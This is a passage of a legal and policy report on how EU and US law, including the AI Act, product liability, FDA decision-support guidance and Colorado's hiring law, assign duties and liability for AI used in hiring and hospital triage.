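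A company whose model goes into a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help it will supply. The July amendment added fines for failing to do so. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a company can comply if it lets anyone download its model and never learns who did.

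### Where hospitals and employers differ

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must identify who could be harmed and how, describe the human oversight, and plan what to do if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, so it can apply to most European hospitals but not to most private employers. A city council that screens job applicants with AI would have to do the assessment too.

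Private employers may still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and must use the system provider's information when they prepare one. The July amendment lets hospitals reuse relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment in their fundamental rights assessment.

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must also inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it. An outside applicant isn't yet a worker, so for a hiring tool this duty matters mainly when existing staff apply for internal posts. Outside applicants get notice under a different paragraph, which requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system is used to make or assist decisions about them.

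Triage software rates patients, so nurses would not normally count as subject to it. But Annex III also lists systems intended to monitor or evaluate workers. If a vendor designed its triage software to rate individual nurses by how often they agreed with it, a European hospital, as their employer, could have to notify those nurses and their representatives.

### Sifting 400 CVs with a chatbot

Suppose an employer receives 400 CVs. Reading each one for three minutes would take 20 hours, so an HR manager uploads them to a general-purpose chatbot, asks for the best 40 and reads only those.

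This is a high-risk use. The chatbot is evaluating people, so the exceptions don't apply, and it makes no difference how carefully the manager reads the 40 CVs. Who owes the provider's duties depends on how the chatbot company describes its product. The European Commission's draft points to three possible results:

1. The company presents the chatbot as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude hiring. Hiring is then one of its intended purposes. The chatbot is high-risk, the company is its provider and the employer is only a deployer.
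2. The company's terms of service forbid hiring, but its marketing shows recruiters using the chatbot. The disclaimer fails, and the result is the same.
3. The company excludes hiring clearly in all its materials. The chatbot becomes high-risk only when the employer gives it a new purpose. Under Article 25, the employer is now the provider.

The third result is very burdensome for an employer trying to save 20 hours of reading, because it would add a provider's duties to the employer's duties as a deployer. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a provider has to manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess and declare that the system meets the Act's requirements, put a CE mark on it and register it.

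The employer may also be unable to comply. The Act normally requires the original provider to help the new one by sharing documentation, explaining known failures and giving it access for testing. But that duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that excluded hiring in all its materials has probably done this. The employer would then have to document a system it can't inspect, without the original provider's help. This is fair to the chatbot company, which tried to prevent the use, but it makes the third case close to a ban in practice.

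The employer has easier options. It could ask the chatbot only to copy each person's qualifications and work history into a table, without judging them. That would probably be a procedural or preparatory task, but someone would still have to assess all 400 people. It could also buy a hiring tool from a vendor that accepts the provider's duties. It should then keep its own brand off the tool, because rebranding a high-risk system can also make a company its provider.

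Data Protection Report warns that employers can accidentally become providers, including by building an AI agent to sift CVs. It recommends policies and technical controls to prevent this. It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider if one employee uploads CVs to a chatbot against company rules, since it is debatable whether the employer has then changed the chatbot's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

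### The new dates, and triage tools that are medical devices

Employers and hospitals don't yet have to comply with the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| System | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model (documentation duties) | 2 August 2025 |
| Hiring tool | 2 December 2027 |
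| Triage tool that is not a medical device | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage tool that is a medical device and needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The last row probably covers most of the serious triage software. A program that estimates a patient's risk of dying is likely to be a medical device, and EU device law requires an outside assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. If the manufacturer can assess a device without an outside body, the device does not meet the Annex I conditions, and the earlier date seems to apply.

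The European Commission's draft supports the later date for a triage device that needs an outside assessment, but it is slightly ambiguous because it classifies such a device under Annex I and also describes it as falling within the triage entry in Annex III. Under the July amendment, the provider of a system that belongs to both lists follows the assessment procedure in device law, but the amendment doesn't settle which starting date applies.

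The classification affects the hospital's duties as well as the date. The duty to tell people about a system and the duty to carry out a fundamental rights assessment apply only to Annex III systems. If a triage device counts only under Annex I, a hospital might owe its patients neither, even though it would owe them both for a simpler tool that makes no clinical judgement. That would be perverse, and a cautious hospital would do both anyway.

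Device law may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). The devices would remain within the Act's scope, and the Commission could add AI requirements through device law. The July amendment did not adopt the proposal. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, reported that the member states had insisted on keeping both sets of rules, and it then focused on the separate revision of device law.

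The high-risk rules will apply to a system that is on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without following the rules, and the wording appears to exempt employers that use the tool as well. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change, and this deadline may apply to many public hospitals.

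The value of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. AI companies often retrain their products or replace the underlying model, but a vendor that wants to stay exempt has a reason not to, even if retraining would reduce bias. It is also unclear whether a tool trained separately for each hospital, such as TriageGO, counts as a single "type and model".

### Compensation for an injured patient

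The EU's new product liability directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

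Suppose the patient with the torn aorta had gone to a European hospital that used a newly released triage tool. If the family sued the developer there with enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The evidence might include the cut-offs that American vendors treat as proprietary. If the developer refused, the court could presume that the tool was defective.

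A court can also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A triage tool that made it needlessly hard for nurses to override a bad rating could breach Article 14 of the AI Act, and the family could use the breach to support their claim. They could do so only once Article 14 applied to the tool, which for most triage devices means August 2028 at the earliest. Until then, they would have to rely on existing device law.

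The developer would probably blame the nurse who accepted the level 4. Under the directive, another person's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim if a defect also caused the harm. The developer could still argue that there was no defect because it sold the tool as a source of suggestions for nurses to check. That argument is weak if the developer knew how little time and information nurses would have to check them.

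Causation remains difficult to prove. The directive lets courts presume a causal link in some cases, but the developer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the two-hour wait added little to the patient's risk of death.

A hospital that only uses the tool isn't its manufacturer, so claims against the hospital and the nurse still depend mainly on national negligence law. The hospital may be treated as a manufacturer if it builds its own software or substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* suggests that even reconfiguring a product could make an organisation liable as a manufacturer. A hospital that retrained a triage model on its own patients without the vendor's involvement would risk this liability.

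The hospital may also hold evidence that the family needs. The directive's disclosure rule applies to defendants, so a family who sued only the developer might not be able to use it to get the hospital's evidence. The AI Act requires the hospital to keep logs for at least six months, but patients have three years to sue after they learn of the damage and its cause. Hospitals should therefore keep triage logs for as long as a patient could bring a claim.

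The directive can also make component suppliers liable. Kociok (2026), in *New German Product Liability Regime*, reports that under Germany's bill a component manufacturer may be liable if it agreed to have its component integrated and the component caused the damage. This could cover a company that licensed its model to a triage vendor, though a company that prohibited medical use could argue that it never agreed to the integration. Clear prohibitions could therefore protect a model provider under both the AI Act and product liability law.

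Software on the market by 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update could later bring it under the new ones.

Countries must also put the directive into national law, and many started late. Jones Day found that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other countries had published drafts. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* reports that Germany's bill was still before parliament that month. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, although its government said it would be on time. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Irish patient injured by new software could be left with the old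 law until the new one takes effect.

The directive does not bind the UK. The UK's Law Commission proposed similar treatment of software in October 2026 but does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

### Compensation for a rejected applicant

The product liability directive gives a rejected applicant almost no help. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Under its preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. An applicant who became psychologically ill after a biased rejection might try to claim, but would have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, a test that fits unfair rankings poorly.

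The applicant's main claim is therefore against the employer under equality law. The European Commission points out that this law already applies to access to employment, even before a formal recruitment procedure begins. If the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Those facts are difficult to obtain. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that a rejected applicant was not entitled to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count against the employer.

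People can also claim compensation under the GDPR for financial or other harm caused by a violation, from a vendor as well as an employer. An applicant could base a claim on a violation of the rules on solely automated decisions, which since the SCHUFA ruling can cover a score the employer relies on heavily. The applicant still has to prove actual harm, and someone who ranked 200th out of 400 may have lost very little even if the employer broke the law.

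The AI Act can help with evidence once its rules apply. Applicants will learn that the employer used a high-risk system, and Article 86 will entitle many of them to an explanation of its role in the decision. Public bodies that enforce equality law will be able to obtain documents from the vendor or employer through the AI regulator. Their access could matter more than individual requests because the documents may cover thousands of applicants.

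The July amendment also made it easier for employers to look for such disparities themselves. The GDPR strictly limits the use of data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive characteristics, but deployers may now use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet a list of safeguards. This is optional, whereas New York City's law requires audits of the tools it covers.

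In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made compensation easier to obtain, and it gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, at a time of wider concern about over-regulation. An applicant who discovers in 2028 that an employer gave its reviewers no training or authority can complain to the regulator, which can fine the employer but can't award the applicant compensation.

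## United States rules for hospitals, employers and their suppliers

Giving a clinician the final say can help exempt a tool from medical device regulation in the United States, although it does not change how EU law classifies the tool. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that helps diagnose or treat patients. But in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software on condition that, among other things, a clinician can check the basis for its recommendations. Suppliers of exempt software avoid the FDA's device requirements, which can include getting clearance or approval before selling it.

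### Four conditions for the exemption

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the statute. Software must meet all four conditions:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
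3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Routine vital signs generally don't count as a "pattern", so a triage tool that uses one set of readings could meet the first condition. Software that tracks a patient's pulse and oxygen levels hour by hour could not meet it.

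The independent-review condition depends on what the supplier intends and provides, so a product could meet it even if every nurse accepted every recommendation unread. For this condition, the FDA recommends that suppliers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also show when data about the patient are missing or unexpected. These recommendations apply even if the algorithm is proprietary.

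One of the FDA's examples shows how much explanation it wants. A tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The clinician has enough time to assess its suggestions, but the tool is still a device because the supplier doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the details of the datasets or the variables that most influenced each recommendation.

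The FDA adds that some developers may need to test whether users can properly review the software's recommendations. These tests would be a good opportunity to plant errors and measure the share that users catch, but the agency doesn't ask for that measurement.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. The guidance isn't legally binding, but suppliers can use it to see which products the agency intends to pursue.

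The FDA interprets the statute as exempting software that offers options, but not software that gives a specific output or directive. The biggest change is that the FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. An example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history.

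Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the FDA has only said it will not act. Its interpretation of the statute is the same as before, and it could change its mind without a new law. The FDA also hasn't explained how a supplier should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate.

The FDA also now considers urgency mainly under the independent-review condition. According to the National Law Review, the 6 January version removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the condition about recommendations. One such reference remained, possibly by oversight, and the 29 January version corrected this. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's note, discusses the FDA's decision to move automation bias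 to the independent-review condition too.

These changes don't help suppliers of tools for urgent decisions much. The FDA still says that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can't meet the independent-review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

### Why triage software is probably a device

The guidance classes software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device, which would cover alerts like Epic's. It also includes software that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre. None of its examples is a tool that rates every emergency patient from 1 to 5, but several pairs of examples come close:

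| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA will regulate as a device |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of future heart problems | Estimates the risk of a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain from an injury or another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

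A tool like TriageGO is much closer to the second column because it estimates the risk of death in hospital or intensive care, and a nurse uses the result within minutes. It is therefore probably a device, even though the nurse makes the final decision. The same goes for software that assesses the patient whose back pain turned out to be a torn aorta.

### Does the evidence support the exemption?

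The exemption assumes that clinicians will use their own judgement if they have enough time and can see the basis for a recommendation. The experiments described earlier give little support for this. Wrong advice misled physicians in the first Qazi trial even though they had time to check it, and seeing GPT-4's reasoning didn't help radiologists reject its errors in the study by Spitzer and colleagues.

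The FDA's preference for several options over one has a similar problem, because those radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis far more often when it came at the top of a list. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that a list can mislead people at least as badly as a single recommendation.

The FDA says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing one paper, which M.L. Cummings wrote for an aerospace conference in 2004. This is plausible, since a clinician with no time can't check anything. But in the TriageGO study, nurses who usually agreed with the tool generally outperformed it, despite having only minutes per patient. They could also see and question the patient. Such independent evidence may matter more for catching errors than a good explanation from the software.

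The FDA is right to regulate urgent tools. If clinicians can't be relied on to catch a tool's mistakes, someone should check the tool before hospitals buy it. But the same reasoning applies to many tools that clinicians use without hurrying. A better exemption would require the supplier to test typical users with planted errors and show that they catch a reasonable share without overriding too many correct recommendations.

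### The hospital's duty to look for discrimination

Hospitals have duties whether or not the FDA regulates the tool. A federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210 (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*), covers organisations that receive federal health funding, which includes nearly all American hospitals. Hospitals must not use patient care decision support tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

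TriageGO's inputs include age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify the tool, but using those inputs doesn't make it unlawful. Age is relevant to how likely a patient is to deteriorate, and removing it could make the tool worse for older people. The hospital would still be subject to the general ban on discrimination if age were removed.

According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the regulation also covers flowcharts used for triage, so going back to paper wouldn't end these duties either.

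The regulation doesn't require a clinician to review each recommendation, and case-by-case review would be a poor way to find group bias. A hospital would learn more by checking whether the tool underestimates urgency more often for critically ill women than for critically ill men, and whether nurses' overrides reduce the gap. The duty falls on the hospital, not on a vendor that only supplies the software, so the hospital should get the vendor to promise to disclose the tool's inputs.

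The regulation's status is slightly uncertain. In October 2025, a court in Mississippi vacated parts of the wider rule that contains it. The case, *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, was about whether the rule could treat gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The federal health department, HHS (2026), gave notice of the order in June. The text of 92.210 was still in the federal code in February 2026. Its duties on race, age and disability therefore appear to survive, but hospitals should check how the order affects its reference to sex.

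Some states go further and require a professional to review AI output. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients that they use it. It is unclear whether suggesting a triage level counts as diagnosis. California's Senate Bill 1120 requires that a qualified health professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, but it applies to health insurers, not triage nurses.

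### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI act was the first American law to put broad duties on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

Colorado's law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision about someone's job, among other things. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law has no general exemption for decisions a person reviews, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who looks at an AI ranking and mainly interviews the applicants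 with the highest scores. The law may apply even though the manager makes the final choice. This test is much harder to avoid than New York City's, which depends on how much weight the employer says it gives the score.

An October draft of the state's rules went further. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that if a decision-maker saw a tool's output and made a matching decision, the draft presumed that the tool had materially influenced the decision. The employer could try to prove otherwise. This presumption would sometimes be wrong, because a good recruiter and a good tool often agree independently. But only the employer has the records that could show this, so it makes sense for the employer to bear the burden of proof.

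Employers covered by the law must:

- tell applicants that they use the tool before it influences a decision;
- explain a rejection and the tool's role in it within 30 days;
- tell applicants who ask how to correct inaccurate personal data;
- give rejected applicants who ask a chance of "meaningful human review", as far as this is commercially reasonable;
- keep records for at least three years.

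The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and training in how to review it. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which in hiring would normally include the application. They also need enough information about the tool's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors, and must be someone who "does not default to the system output". That last requirement is more direct than anything in California's test of human involvement, but it is still hard to prove from the reviewer's decisions alone.

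Applicants can use this right only after the employer has rejected them, when someone else may already have the job. The statute doesn't require the employer to keep the job open. The employer can also refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the final rules list factors for judging this, including potential harm, cost, feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. An employer that refuses must support its decision with specific evidence.

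Vendors must tell employers what the tool is for, what data they trained it on, when not to use it, and how to monitor it and carry out human review. They must also give notice of significant updates.

Applicants can't sue for breaches of these duties. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed. Enforcement may also start late because the AI company xAI has challenged the law in court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file a motion to block the law. The state adopted the rules on 19 November, so xAI has until 17 December. The attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on the motion.

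This law exempts most hospitals except when they act as employers. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, but a patient whom the software rated too low has no right to human review under the law.

### Illinois and California

Illinois House Bill 3773, in force since January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions. Employers also can't use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected characteristics, and they must give notice that they use AI for these purposes. The amendment applies to employers, not vendors, and doesn't require human review.

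California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025. They apply existing discrimination law to software that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so employers aren't exempt just because a recruiter checks the result. Vendors can be liable if they count as the employer's agents. The regulations don't give rejected applicants a right to human review. In a discrimination case, an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, can count as evidence.

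California's separate privacy regulations provide an opt-out or a human appeal, but only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for tools that an employer uses only to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant rejected by such a tool may therefore have no appeal under these rules.

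| Rules | Do they bind the vendor? | Do they require human review or appeal? | When do they apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Yes | On request after a rejection, if commercially reasonable | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Not directly | No | Since January 2026 |
| California civil rights | If the vendor is the employer's agent | No | Since October 2025 |
| California privacy | Mainly the employer | Opt-out or appeal, with an exception for many hiring tools | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

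### What model providers require

Companies that build general-purpose models set their own rules on human review. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in employment and medicine without human review. They also barred tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement from a licensed professional.

Anthropic's September 2025 policy was more specific about who should review the output. For high-risk uses, including healthcare and hiring, it required a professional qualified in the field to do so before the customer finalised a decision. But this applied to consumer-facing uses, so it might not cover a tool that only nurses see. Google's December 2024 policy required "human supervision" of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment and healthcare. This is looser than Anthropic's requirement,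 because someone could supervise a system without reading each case.

These policies can change, so a deployer needs to check the current version. As of those dates, none of the three set a minimum review time per case or a rate at which reviewers must catch errors. An employer whose manager clicked through 600 rejections could therefore claim to have met a requirement for human review, much as it could under a weak law.

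Colorado's law doesn't cover a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and the provider's acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them. A policy that allows these uses with human review may not be enough, because it doesn't prohibit them. An employer that sets up a chatbot to rank applicants can't rely on the exemption, even if the provider's policy prohibits that use, because the employer intends the chatbot for a consequential decision.

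The Colorado law also covers companies that supply components designed or marketed for decision tools. A model provider that sells its model for ranking applicants could therefore be a developer with its own duties. The provider isn't a developer if a vendor builds the model into a hiring tool without the provider's knowledge.

### How contracts move duties and costs

Suppose a model provider requires human review. To comply, a vendor that builds a triage tool on the model puts the same requirement in its contract with the hospital, and the hospital tells its nurses to check every recommendation. The duty ends up with a nurse who has three minutes per patient. If the nurse misses an error, the vendor can say the hospital broke the contract, and the provider can say the vendor did.

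A disclaimer that "AI can make mistakes" similarly lets the supplier argue that the reviewer should have caught the error, though this argument is weak if reviewers had no time to check. The disclaimer may also help show that the supplier gave an adequate warning.

In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses. For example, a hospital might promise to reimburse the vendor for any claim by a patient. If a court orders the vendor to pay a family $2 million, the vendor has to pay and can then try to recover the money from the hospital. If the hospital can't pay, the vendor bears the loss.

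Contracts can also cap what one company owes the other. If the vendor's liability is capped at $200,000 and the family wins $2 million from the hospital, the hospital may have to cover the other $1.8 million itself, even if the software caused the whole problem.

Colorado restricts contract clauses that make an employer cover a vendor's discrimination losses. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 60% at fault and the employer 40%. If the employer had agreed to cover all the vendor's discrimination losses, it would normally pay the full $100,000. Under the new law, the clause is void to the extent that it covers the vendor's own discriminatory acts, so the vendor pays its $60,000 share. The vendor can still buy insurance, and the clause can still protect it if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor never intended and the vendor met its duty to provide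 information.

The Colorado restriction doesn't cover ordinary malpractice or product liability claims by patients. Hospitals therefore need to negotiate the contract terms for those claims themselves, and a small hospital may have little power to change a large vendor's standard contract.

These clauses generally don't take away the family's or the applicant's right to sue, because neither agreed to the contract. But the contract can affect whether the claim succeeds, because it is evidence of who was supposed to do what. In *Sampson*, an agreement that left medical decisions to the clinic helped the software company defeat a negligence claim.

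The same evidence can help the injured person. If an employer promised its vendor that a trained recruiter would read every application, a rejected applicant can use that promise to show that the employer knew review was necessary. The employer will then struggle to explain a log with no record of anyone opening the application.
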